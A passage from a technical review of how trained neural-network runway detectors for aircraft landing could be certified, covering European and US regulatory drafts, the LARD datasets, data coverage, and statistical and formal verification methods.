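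The draft keeps the existing standards in place. Developers still use ARP4754B for the system and DO-178C and DO-254 for ordinary software and hardware. Between these levels, the draft adds the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained networks and the data processing they need to run, all assessed as a single unit. In the landing system, the corner network and the software that crops and resizes its input could form one constituent. The draft sets objectives for each constituent's requirements, data, training and testing. The severity of a failure determines which objectives apply and how much evidence they need.

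The first edition covers only networks trained on labelled examples and fixed before entering service. In aircraft, it applies only up to level C, so developers must first complete a hazard assessment and cannot use the document if the result is level A or B. For air traffic systems on the ground, the draft allows one level higher than EASA will initially accept. The draft leaves out information security and human factors, which EASA includes in its own framework.

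The committee differs from EASA on failure rates. It regards a trained network, once deployed, as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting a stated level of error. These positions are compatible only if "correct" means that the network's error rate is within the threshold, not that each output is right. Engineers would still need to include the accepted error rate in the fault tree, or they would be assessing safety as if the network never made mistakes.

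The committee has repeatedly needed more time. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft in autumn 2026, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Two companion documents, one with supporting information and the other with worked examples, have a target of June 2027. A developer can use the draft to prepare, but it is not yet a settled means of compliance because its objectives may still change.

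### The rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but it deals with civil aviation mainly through aviation law. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety, so that detailed aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer of a landing system would therefore meet them through EASA's rules and approval process.

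EASA is writing those rules under task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list responding to the AI Act as the first objective. The first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) confirms its number and date. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, acceptable ways of meeting them, and guidance. EASA intends the framework to apply first to the areas of aviation identified in Article 108, and potentially to others later.

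The proposal is not yet law. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) said it was planned for 2026, but AVweb still described it as forthcoming in September. The second proposal matters for landing systems because a general specification for data and training does not explain how to apply it when approving a particular aircraft.

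EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. Issue 02, from March 2024, covered AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that acts under a person's full oversight (Level 2). The new issue adds Level 3, in which a person may supervise from a distance or play no part during the operation. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge.

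Daedalean's advisory display belongs to the lower half of Level 1 because it only gives the pilot information. Connecting it to an autopilot would raise it to Level 2 or higher, and a landing with nobody able to intervene would be Level 3. These levels describe who is in control, and Issue 02 limits them separately from the assurance levels. Even if new guidance covered Level 3, a fully automatic landing would still be unacceptable while the bar on assurance levels A and B remained.

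A company can still seek approval before the rules are final. EASA can write the concept paper's objectives into a certification review item, a document that records how the agency and an applicant will handle an unusual issue in one project. This gives the applicant firm objectives to meet, but another applicant with a similar camera might have to agree on different terms.

### The position in the United States

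The FAA's general policy, set out in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, is to work within the existing aviation system, begin with lower-risk uses and draw on industry standards. The FAA also distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service, because a network that keeps learning could change after the tests that justified its approval.

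*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US Department of Transportation's library, covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. It evaluates current verification methods and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a separate check monitors the learned component during flight, and contingency management, or planning what the aircraft does when something goes wrong. For a landing camera, the check could reject the network's position estimate, and the aircraft could then go around. The report's research recommendations do not bind the FAA or an applicant.

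The two agencies differ mainly in how they are developing their requirements. EASA has published its own detailed objectives, which extend to ethics and human factors, and is turning them into specifications, partly because the AI Act calls for them. The FAA's roadmap depends more on existing rules and on standards written with industry. The agencies differ less on technical matters. EASA also expects in-flight checks for images outside the ODD, and both agencies have liaison members on the SAE and EUROCAE committee. According to SAE Update (2024), the committee has compared its objectives with EASA's, and the two regulators are working to harmonise their approaches. If both accept the finished standard, a manufacturer could use much of the same evidence in Europe and the US; otherwise, it may have to prepare separate cases for the same network.

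### Whether regulators have certified a learned vision system

Approvals have been expected for some time. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first applications might appear within 12 months, starting with runway overrun alerting and followed by traffic detection. An overrun alerting system warns the crew when the aircraft is unlikely to stop before the end of the runway. It doesn't need a camera, so its approval would be little guide to approving learned vision. A camera that detects other aircraft would be a closer precedent, although pilots who receive no alert can still look out for traffic themselves. Neither approval would settle how to approve a network whose position estimate guides the aircraft as it lands.

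EASA's public accounts from September 2026 do not mention a certified learned vision system. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists its guidance, proposed rules and research, and says the industry is already exploring AI that assists aircrew. AVweb reported that developers at the agency's AI conference that month demonstrated tools for cockpit decisions, safety reports and certification paperwork. None of the finalists it described was a landing camera.

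## Defining the operating conditions and building the image data

An operational design domain (ODD) is useful only if an engineer can decide whether any given image falls inside it. Developers therefore describe the conditions with parameters that have units and limits, because a description such as "a normal approach in good weather" is too vague. Makers of self-driving cars usually start from traffic scenarios, but *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) starts from the parameters of the data. It sorts the data that a system may encounter by how that data affects the whole system.

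### Choosing the parameters and their limits

The aircraft's position and attitude are the easiest conditions to quantify. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) set ranges for them when the dataset was first built, and *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revised those ranges for its successor.

| Parameter | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 148 m to 5.6 km before the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km before the threshold |
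| Glide angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Lateral angle from the centreline | ±4° | ±3° |
| Yaw relative to the runway | ±10° | ±24°, narrowing to ±18.5° within 2.5 km |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30°, narrowing to ±15° within 4.5 km and ±10° within 2.5 km |

The near limit in the first column conflicts with LARD's requirement that the whole runway be in view. The aiming point lies 300 m beyond the threshold, so an aircraft 148 m short of the aiming point is already over the runway, with the runway's near corners behind the camera. Limits that look reasonable individually can contradict each other, and an engineer can check for this before collecting any pictures by projecting the runway into the image at the extremes of every range.

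The camera belongs in the ODD for the same reason. In a crosswind, the pilot points the nose into the wind to stay on the centreline. At 70 knots, a 20-knot crosswind requires about 17° of yaw. The example camera covers only 15.2° to either side, so the threshold would be outside the image. The developer has to limit the permitted crosswind or fit a wider lens. A 60° field of view, as in LARD 2.0, would be wide enough, but on the same sensor each pixel would then cover 0.29 m at 1 km instead of 0.14 m.

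Weather is harder to put into numbers. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) translate it into image properties such as brightness and contrast, and note that each translation needs a justification. Translating haze into a limit on the picture's average contrast, for example, would hide how much contrast varies along the runway. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. At Daedalean's minimum visibility of 4 km, with the aircraft 1 km from the threshold of the example runway, the near corners keep 47% of their contrast and the far corners 5%. The ODD therefore needs a joint limit on visibility and distance, or on visibility and runway length.

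Cappi and colleagues sorted the features of a scene by how much a person relies on them to recognise a runway. The runway's four-sided shape, sharp edges and main markings are essential. The control tower and tyre marks help, but a runway may lack them. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. The images collected must vary most in the features that shouldn't matter, or the network may come to depend on them. The sorting also changes with distance, because from several kilometres away the markings are invisible and a runway looks much like a stretch of motorway.

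LARD's remaining conditions are a runway with threshold stripes, only one runway that the aircraft is in position to land on, and clear daylight. The last condition was needed because Google Earth Studio, which rendered the pictures, could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. Cappi and colleagues therefore applied the same limit to the ODD of the whole system. This is legitimate, but it means the crew are not allowed to use the system in rain.

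### How the combinations multiply

Suppose a developer divides distance into four bands, and glide angle, lateral angle and yaw into three each. That gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 geometric combinations. Four kinds of light (high sun, low sun ahead, low sun behind, overcast), three bands of visibility, three runway surfaces (dry, wet, snow-covered) and three classes of width and markings also give 108 combinations. Pairing every geometric combination with every one of these gives 108 × 108 = 11,664 cells, without counting pitch, roll and falling rain or snow.

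One approach covers all four distance bands, but only one combination of light, weather and runway. If it also stays in one band of each angle, covering the geometry under one set of conditions takes 27 approaches, and covering every cell once takes 2,916. Thirty approaches per cell would take 87,480, or 24 years at ten a day, assuming conditions such as snow and low sun were available whenever needed. If all 30 approaches in a cell succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in that cell is below about 10%.

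Developers can remove cells by narrowing the ODD. For example, excluding snow-covered runways removes a third of them. They can also remove combinations that cannot occur, giving a written reason for each. For the remaining cells, they need images that can be produced without flying.

### How LARD and LARD 2.0 produce labelled images

Both datasets use a virtual globe or flight simulator to render images. Someone first records the latitude, longitude and altitude of a runway's four corners. A script then picks camera poses within the approach ranges, and the tool renders an image from each. The labelling software uses the pinhole model to project the corner coordinates into each image from its camera pose, so one set of coordinates can label any number of images of that runway.

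| | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 16,645 | 115,259 |
| Real images | 103 | None |
| Image sources | Google Earth Studio, landing videos | Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane, Microsoft Flight Simulator |
| Airports in the synthetic images | 16 for training, 40 for testing | 260 |
| Synthetic image size in pixels | 2448 × 2648 | 1024 × 1024 |

The LARD 2.0 total comes from the dataset's conference presentation, *LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025). The first version has about 450 training images for each of 32 runways. The second has 30 per runway from each source but covers about 980 runways. This is a better use of effort because extra views of one runway do little to improve the network's performance on others. The second version also adds airports with several runways, which handle 80% of commercial traffic.

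LARD 2.0's wide field of view and small images make it better suited to finding a runway than to measuring one. At 6 km, a 50 m wide runway spans about 7 pixels in its images and 61 in the example camera's. A developer can change the image size and field of view in the scenario file and render the views again, but this won't add detail to the underlying satellite photographs.

The plan called for 30 images of each of 980 runways from each of five sources, or 147,000 in total. About a fifth failed quality control, for reasons such as a camera position inside a hillside or runway markings that were missing or badly distorted. About 92% of the planned images from Flight Simulator passed, compared with 62% from Bing Maps. If hilly airports lost more images than flat ones, the dataset has the fewest images where approaches are most difficult, so a developer should compare the discarded images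 with the ODD as carefully as the remaining ones.

Bougacha and colleagues describe two other public runway datasets, BARS and the Runway Landing Dataset, which both mark the runway's outline pixel by pixel. The Runway Landing Dataset also covers full landing sequences in varied weather, which LARD lacks. However, both datasets come wholly or mainly from X-Plane, and the LARD 2.0 experiments give reason to be wary of training on that simulator alone.

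### Errors in the data and how they show

The LARD 2.0 team started from an open database of runway corners and found that its positions were usually off by a few metres. An error of 3 m at a distance of 1 km shifts a label by about 3 pixels in a LARD 2.0 image and 22 in one from the example camera. The corner network of Valentin and colleagues had a mean error below one pixel, so label errors of this size would be larger than the network's own. Positions also differ between sources, because each source aligns its photographs with the ground differently.

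Bougacha and colleagues therefore corrected the coordinates separately for each source. They placed a virtual camera straight above each threshold, discarded views with missing markings, and trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled images to find the threshold stripes. They then calculated the latitude and longitude of the runway corners from the lower corners of the stripes in the image. The labels now depend on another learned model, so someone still has to check a sample by eye.

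The corrected coordinates match the image but not necessarily the real runway. They are suitable for training, where the label must sit on the painted corner. In flight, the solver needs surveyed coordinates, because a 3 m error in the runway's database position shifts the aircraft's estimated position by 3 m, a quarter of the 12 m sideways limit derived earlier. A developer needs both sets of coordinates and must keep them separate.

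The way a label error changes with distance often reveals its source. Wrong runway coordinates affect only one runway, and the offset in pixels doubles each time the distance halves. A wrong camera angle shifts the labels by nearly the same number of pixels on every runway at every distance. Hand-marking errors scatter in all directions and stay about the same size in pixels, so they cause the largest position errors in metres when the aircraft is far from the runway. Plotting the gap between the label and the visible corner against distance for each runway will usually distinguish the three.

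Labelling real flights automatically is difficult mainly because the camera's angle isn't known exactly, whereas a simulator provides the exact pose. For the example camera, an attitude error of 0.1° moves every projected corner by 13 pixels. Ducoffe and colleagues labelled their real images by hand and stopped at 103 because the work was slow.

Leakage occurs when images of the same runway appear in both training and test sets. The network can then score well by memorizing the place, and the problem shows only when its score falls at a new airport. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, avoided this by assigning each runway to only one set, 22 for training and 5 for validation. Splitting by runway name can still cause leakage, because the two ends of a strip have different names, as with Toulouse's 14R and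 32L. LARD 2.0 divides its data by airport, half for training and half for testing, which also keeps the five renderings of each runway in the same set.

For the same reason, a large test set can prove only so much. LARD's synthetic test set has 2,212 images but only 79 runways. If a network handled all 79 perfectly, its failure rate on new runways could still be nearly 4%, or higher if runways at the same airport resemble each other.

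Some of the data may lie outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 of LARD's training images against the approach ranges and found that only 7,868 (64%) were inside them. One likely reason is that the generator drew each pose parameter from a bell curve centred on the middle of its range, so some values could fall outside it. If each of six parameters independently stays within its limits in 93% of images, all six do in only about 65%.

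Images just outside the approach ranges can still be useful. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways within the ranges and another that also learned from runways slightly outside them. The first found 4,632 of the 8,178 near-boundary runways in the test set, and the second found 7,808. But on a detection score from 0 to 1 that counted only runways within the ranges, the second fell from 0.70 to 0.63, because every near-boundary runway that it found counted as a false detection. For landing, this matters most at airports with parallel runways, where the neighbouring runway may be just outside the ranges.

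Missing weather is the easiest gap to overlook, because a test set without fog cannot reveal a weakness in fog. LARD records the airport, runway, pose and time of day for each image, but not the weather or lighting, so Dario and colleagues could check only the geometry. They therefore added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness changes to the test images, each at three strengths. This is easy to do and keeps the labels valid. However, a filter that applies the same haze to the whole image would be wrong for a runway whose far end is four times as distant as its near end. Flight simulators can vary haze with distance, and Bougacha and colleagues plan to use them for weather and night scenes.

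### From synthetic to real images

No LARD publication reports how much performance drops between synthetic and real images. Ducoffe and colleagues set measuring the drop as a task for others and reserved images of five runways that appear in both synthetic and real form. All the scores in *LARD 2.0* are for synthetic images. Pagetti and colleagues ran a detector on a cockpit video of a landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset, but only as a demonstration, and they gave no scores.

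Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven copies of the same detector on different mixtures of the five sources. The copy trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Copies trained on Bing Maps or ArcGIS did well on each other's images, since both sources lay flat satellite photographs over the terrain, but less well on images from the simulators. The copy trained on all five had the best average. If a network can fail when only the rendering software changes, a developer can't assume that it will work on images from a real camera. Mixing sources probably helps, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helps on real images.

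LARD's 103 real images are too few to show reliably whether a detector performs worse on real images than on synthetic ones. If it found the runway in 98 of them, its true success rate could be between about 89% and 98%, so a drop of several percentage points from its synthetic score could go unnoticed. The real images also come from online videos with no record of the aircraft's position, so they can be used to check where the network places the runway corners but not the resulting position error in metres. They differ from the synthetic images in more than realism, because the cameras were in cockpits, which moved the runway towards the lower right of the picture and sometimes hid a corner.

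A fairer comparison would pair each real image, recorded by a test aircraft along with its precise pose, with a rendering of the same runway from the same pose. Any difference in corner error within a pair would then come from the image's appearance, not the geometry. The LARD 2.0 generator accepts recorded trajectories, so it can already produce the renderings. Until someone makes this comparison for a particular camera and network, synthetic results are good evidence about geometry but weak evidence about the error rate in service.

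### Showing that the data are complete and representative

Cappi and colleagues take two definitions from the planned industry standard. A dataset is complete to the extent that it covers the ODD. It is representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and each parameter has the distribution the developers specified. The second definition applies to each parameter separately, so a representative dataset can still lack some combinations of conditions. For example, low sun and long range may each appear often enough but never together.

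To check LARD, Cappi and colleagues assumed that the test set represented the ODD and compared the training set with it. Runway positions, box shapes and box sizes matched well, though few boxes were large, which could bias what a network learns about runways seen up close. Because both sets came from the same generator, their similarity is little evidence that either resembles real landings.

Completeness and representativeness also pull against each other. LARD 2.0 draws lateral angles evenly between −3° and +3°, so five-sixths of its poses are more than half a degree off the centreline, where a well-flown approach rarely is. That is good for coverage, but it distorts the average score. The remedy is to measure the failure rate in each cell and weight it by how often that cell occurs in service:

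P(failure) = Σ_c w_c · p_c

where w_c is the share of approaches that fall in cell c and p_c is the failure rate there. Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of ordinary approaches and 5% of those in haze with low sun, which make up 1% of traffic. The rate in service is about 0.15%. A test set split evenly between the two would give 2.6%, and one with no haze would give 0.1%.

Developers can also use records of real approaches to estimate how much of the ODD the data still misses. If 60 of 2,000 recorded approaches were each the only one in its cell, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next approach falls in a cell with no recorded approaches is 60/2,000, or 3%. The estimate holds only if the recorded approaches are typical of those in service, and it depends on how finely the developer divided the ODD into cells.

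The EU's Horizon Europe research programme funded MLEAP, a two-year project in which an outside consortium studied for EASA which methods work in practice. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues drew on over 80 references, identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data, and tried the most promising methods on aviation data. No method they tested could isolate even some of those factors. Most tools measured something related, such as the variety of the samples or their similarity to one another, and an expert had to interpret the result. They recommend using the ODD to set the data requirements in advance and the trained network's errors to find where the data is thin. They tested the methods on transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft and keeping drones clear of other aircraft, so their results don't show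 how well the methods work on runway images.

Experts must therefore use their judgement to decide which parameters matter, where to divide the bands, how many runways are enough for a rare cell, and whether a synthetic image may be used in place of a real one. Cappi and colleagues left the last question for future work. A coverage percentage can't replace these decisions, because a developer can raise it by widening the bands. A reviewer can ask for the reason behind each band, the number of separate runways in each cell, and a list of the cells that contain only synthetic images.

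## Testing the trained model before flight

Before flight, developers can estimate how often the network fails in its operating conditions, which good coverage of those conditions doesn't show. They can test it on landings kept out of training, derive mathematical limits on the failure rate from the training results, or search a simulator for failures. They can also try to prove that the network's output stays within set limits for every image of a certain kind.

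### Counting failures on unseen landings

The 3/n rule used earlier assumes that every landing fails independently with the same probability p. The chance of n landings in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per landing, the developer needs the 300,000 failure-free landings mentioned earlier. A single failure raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/n, so the developer then needs about 474,000 landings in total, with no second failure.

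A network that only just meets the requirement will usually fail this test. If its true failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per landing, it has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 landings without a failure. Even a network with a tenth of that failure rate has only a 74% chance of passing.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a landing camera at Xwing, a Californian company whose cargo airline operated more than 400 flights a week. If the airline recorded every landing, it would need about 14 years to collect 300,000. A requirement of 10⁻⁴ would take 30,000 landings, or about 17 months. After each change to the network, the team could replay the recordings instead of flying the landings again, provided the developers had never seen the recordings.

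The 1,800 frames of a 60-second approach don't count as 1,800 trials, because their errors are correlated. If worn markings make the network misplace a corner, it will probably do so in hundreds of frames, while on a freshly painted runway it may not do so in any. Let ρ be the correlation between failures in two frames of the same approach. For estimating an average failure rate, m frames are worth about

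m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,800 frames are worth about ten, and with ρ = 0.5 they are worth two. When the requirement is a failure rate per landing, the whole approach is one trial, and one clean trial shows only that the rate is below 95%.

The difference is large for Xwing's test set, which had 3,488 real images from nine flights. If the network made no errors on them and every image were independent, its failure rate would be below 0.09%. If each flight counted as one trial instead, the limit would be 28%.

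Durand and colleagues never put images from the same landing in both the training and test sets, but they trained on every runway where the fleet expected to land, including alternates. They call this "healthy" overfitting. It is reasonable for an aircraft that will land only on those runways, because the test then reflects how the aircraft will be used. The results would not apply to a new runway, and might not apply to a familiar one if it were repainted.

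A test set also loses value each time developers use it to choose between networks. Suppose 14 versions all have a true failure rate exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed by luck would be 51%. Xwing planned for a separate certification team to hold the test images, run each network on them and return only the results.

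Common machine learning scores can't replace a count of failures. On its validation images, Xwing's network reached an average precision of 0.89 for the box around the runway and 0.99 for the corners. Average precision combines how closely the predictions match the labels with how well the confidence scores separate good predictions from bad ones. A score of 0.99 doesn't mean that 1% of landings fail, and it can't be compared with a 12 m limit on sideways error.

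### Why generalisation bounds are loose

Developers would need fewer test landings if a generalisation bound could show from the training data that the gap between the model's performance in development and in service was small enough. EASA and Daedalean classified the available bounds in the first of their two joint studies called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN).

The classical bound discussed earlier needs billions of images because it must hold for every possible distribution of images and every network that training could have produced, including one that had memorised its images. Training on real runway images is much less extreme than this worst case, but the formula cannot account for that.

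Bounds for a single finished network, tested on N new images, avoid most of this problem. Hoeffding's inequality is the standard example:

P( E_out − E_test > ε ) ≤ exp(−2 · N · ε²)

where E_out is the error rate in service, E_test is the error rate on the test images and ε is the allowed gap. Yet for ε = 10⁻⁵ and 95% confidence, N is about 15 billion, 50,000 times as many trials as the 3/n rule requires. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the random scatter of a network that fails half the time, and a network that almost never fails has far less scatter. The 3/n rule takes advantage of this, so it suits rare failures much better.

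Many other bounds exist, and some depend on the size of the network's weights instead of their number. Galibert and colleagues updated the CoDANN classification and warned that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used such a measure to choose between two networks would tend to pick the worse one. Even a tight bound would hold only if service images came from the same distribution as the development images, so it wouldn't cover haze that the dataset lacked.

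### The statistical verifier

Durand and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate by sampling the operating conditions in simulation. They treat the network as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. They do this because network designs change too quickly for regulators to certify each one, and because they consider the available formal methods too slow for networks of realistic size.

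They begin with an illustrative hazard assessment, which rates a failure to detect the runway as major, assigns the function to level C and allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. This is looser than the 10⁻⁵ per flight hour that large aeroplanes must usually meet for a major failure. Their argument relies on other software in the aircraft, which checks the network's confidence and the geometry of the corners, looks for sudden jumps in position, and compares the result with satellite navigation and ILS.

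Engineers test the version of the network converted for the aircraft's computer. They give each parameter of the operating conditions a probability distribution. In the example, the two parameters are the glide slope angle, centred on 3° with a standard deviation of 0.3°, and the distance from the runway, up to 4 nautical miles. A search algorithm called Bayesian safety validation then selects which simulated images to test.

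The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the allowed maximum. Durand and colleagues had stopped the search after 33 rounds to show what an applicant could do next. The applicant could restrict the detector to within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which they suggest could bring the example within the limit. The applicant could also improve the network, but the certification team should then describe only the general kind of failure to the developers. If the developers had the failed images, they could train on them, and the next test would prove little. The team can also fly some of the tested conditions to see whether the real camera fails where the simulated one did.

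### Searching a simulator for failures

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, set out the search algorithm and applied it to a runway detector from Xwing. Let x be a set of conditions, here a glide slope angle between 1° and 7° and a distance between 0.1 and 4 nautical miles. Let f(x) be 1 if the detector misses the runway and 0 if it finds it. The quantity to estimate is

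P_fail = ∫ p(x) · f(x) dx

where p(x) is the assumed likelihood of the conditions in service. If the team had drawn conditions at random from p(x), it would have expected only about six failures in 999 images, too few to show where the detector fails.

The algorithm therefore builds a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts whether the detector will fail under conditions not yet tested. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions usually give similar results and becomes less certain further from the tested points. Each round has five steps:

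1. The algorithm picks the conditions where the surrogate is least certain, favouring those that are likely in service.
2. It picks a second set of conditions near the predicted boundary between success and failure, where the predicted failure probability is about 0.5.
3. It draws a third set at random from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, again favouring likely conditions.
4. The flight simulator X-Plane renders an image for each of the three, and the detector processes them.
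5. The algorithm refits the surrogate to all the results so far.

The preference for likely conditions in the first two steps fades over time, so later rounds also explore unusual ones. At the end, the algorithm lays a grid of 500 × 500 points over the two parameters and calculates

P̂_fail = Σᵢ p(xᵢ) · ĝ(xᵢ) / Σᵢ p(xᵢ)

where ĝ(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure at grid point i and 0 if it doesn't.

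After 333 rounds and 999 images, Moss and colleagues had found 571 failures in several separate regions. The algorithm searched for failures, so the share of images that failed (57%) isn't a failure rate. Weighting by likelihood gave an estimated failure rate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which had settled after just over 400 images.

The team also tested the algorithm on three artificial problems with known failure probabilities. After 999 evaluations, its estimates were within 1% of the true values. When the team fitted the same surrogate to points spread evenly or at random, the errors ranged from 0.3% to 58%. All three kinds of test point contribute to the algorithm's accuracy. On one problem, limited to 90 evaluations, the error was 94% when the algorithm only refined boundaries and 3.6% when it used all three.

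These tests are good evidence that the algorithm saves effort when failures form a few compact regions. A real detector might also fail in small, scattered pockets, such as the one distance where a taxiway lines up with the runway's edge. If no test point falls in a pocket, the surrogate will probably predict success there. Unlike the 3/n rule, the grid formula gives no confidence limit that would reveal this possibility.

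The result also depends heavily on p(x). Moss and colleagues gave short distances more weight because a detection matters more there. Durand and colleagues did the same but with a wider spread. Suppose a detector always missed the runway beyond 3 nautical miles and never missed it closer in. The calculated failure probability would be:

| What the calculation counts | Failure probability |
|---|---|
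| Distances weighted as by Moss and colleagues | 0.3% |
| Distances weighted as by Durand and colleagues | 3.8% |
| Time spent at each distance, flying the last 4 nautical miles at constant speed | 25% |
| Approaches from 4 nautical miles with at least one miss | 100% |

The detector is the same in every row, so 5.8 × 10⁻³ is the probability of a miss under one randomly drawn set of conditions. Durand and colleagues can't compare it directly with a requirement of 10⁻⁴ per approach. To do so, they would have to simulate whole approaches and define how long a miss must last before the approach counts as failed.

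Both papers also report a figure of 5.8 × 10⁻³, although their assumed distributions differ and one search ran ten times as long as the other. The papers share an author and concern the same company's detector, so the match is not independent confirmation. An applicant would need to recalculate the figure for one stated set of assumptions.

The other major assumption is that results in X-Plane carry over to a real camera, which the LARD 2.0 experiments suggested may not hold. Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the tested conditions that are safe to fly and comparing the results with the simulator's. They also recommend estimating p(x) from recorded flights.

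Scaling the search to more parameters will be difficult. With two parameters, 999 points are equivalent to a grid of about 32 values per parameter, but with eight, such as weather, time of day, roll and runway type, the grid would have only two to three values per parameter. The time to fit the surrogate also grows with the cube of the number of points. The study counted only missed runways as failures, so a detector that found the runway but misplaced a corner by 50 pixels would have passed. The algorithm could count position errors above 12 m instead, but the developers would have to rerun the search.

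In 2023, both papers reported that Xwing was using the method to supplement its work towards FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. This shows that Xwing considered the method useful for this application, but not that the FAA had accepted the resulting number.

### Proving limits for every image in a set

Formal verification calculates what a system can do for every input in a defined set, instead of testing only some of them. Most of the methods used for landing perception rely on reachability analysis, which computes a region containing every output the system could produce from those inputs. This region may also include outputs the system could never produce. If the whole region lies within safe limits, so does every possible output. If part of it falls outside, the system may be unsafe, or the computed region may be too large.

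Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, apply formal verification to a keypoint network followed by a PnP solver. They try to prove that the pose error stays within specified limits for every image in a set built around one photograph. Their photographs show parked aircraft from above, with 23 keypoints on each, but the calculation has the same two stages as in a landing system.

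They build the set by altering the photograph in several ways and including every possible blend of the results:

X = Σᵢ αᵢ · Xᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

X₀ is the original photograph, the other Xᵢ are the altered copies, and the αᵢ are the proportions in the blend. Blending covers a range of brightness or contrast exactly. It handles moving objects less well, because a blend of two images with a truck in different places shows two faint trucks instead of one solid truck halfway between them. It doesn't cover changes in the camera's viewpoint at all.

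The proof has three steps. Luo and colleagues first work out how a small shift in each keypoint changes the PnP solution, then use this to convert the limits on pose into a pixel tolerance for each keypoint. Next, they replace the last stage of the network with a simpler one that averages the scores over blocks of pixels, because existing verification software handles the original poorly. Finally, the software checks whether the correct block keeps the highest score for every blend.

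They applied the method to two networks, one with about 657,000 parameters and 64 × 64 pixel images, and one with 12 million parameters and 256 × 256 pixel images, which are larger than the 224-pixel crop described earlier. The image changes were small compared with those in flight. Brightness varied by at most two levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and a cloud crossing the sun would change it far more. Other tests added vehicles, people or 3 × 3 blocks of random pixels.

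The pose limits were also loose for a landing. The basic limit was 10° for each angle, and the strictest was 5°. At 1 km, a 5° heading error looks like an 87 m sideways displacement at the threshold. The proof also assumes that the network's scores are symmetrical around their peak and that the PnP solution changes in proportion to the keypoint shifts. Both assumptions are approximations that Luo and colleagues checked by sampling, so the complete argument is partly statistical.

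Giving each keypoint its own tolerance makes the proof stricter than necessary. Suppose the example camera is 1 km from the runway, its orientation is known, and the distance error must stay within 27 m. The measured width can be off by at most 10 pixels, so each near corner can have a tolerance of 5 pixels. If both corners moved 20 pixels in the same direction, the width would be unchanged and the sideways error would be only 2.7 m, but the check would still reject the network. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) addresses this by verifying all the keypoints jointly.

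Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, write the geometry of the camera and runway as a network whose weights they set by hand, which avoids having to verify a trained network. They divide the possible aircraft positions into regions and use reachability analysis to find all the pixels that the runway could occupy for each region. In use, a filter removes all other pixels from the image and searches for the region whose predicted runway lines match what remains.

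A trained network also estimates the position from the filtered image. If its answer lies in the matching region, the system uses it, and if not, the system uses the centre of the region. The proof guarantees that

‖ξ − ξ̂‖ ≤ 4 · L · δ

where ξ is the true position and pitch, ξ̂ is the estimate, δ sets the size of the regions, and L measures how much the position can change for a given change in the image. The guarantee holds whatever the trained network does, which is a major advantage over methods that depend on its weights.

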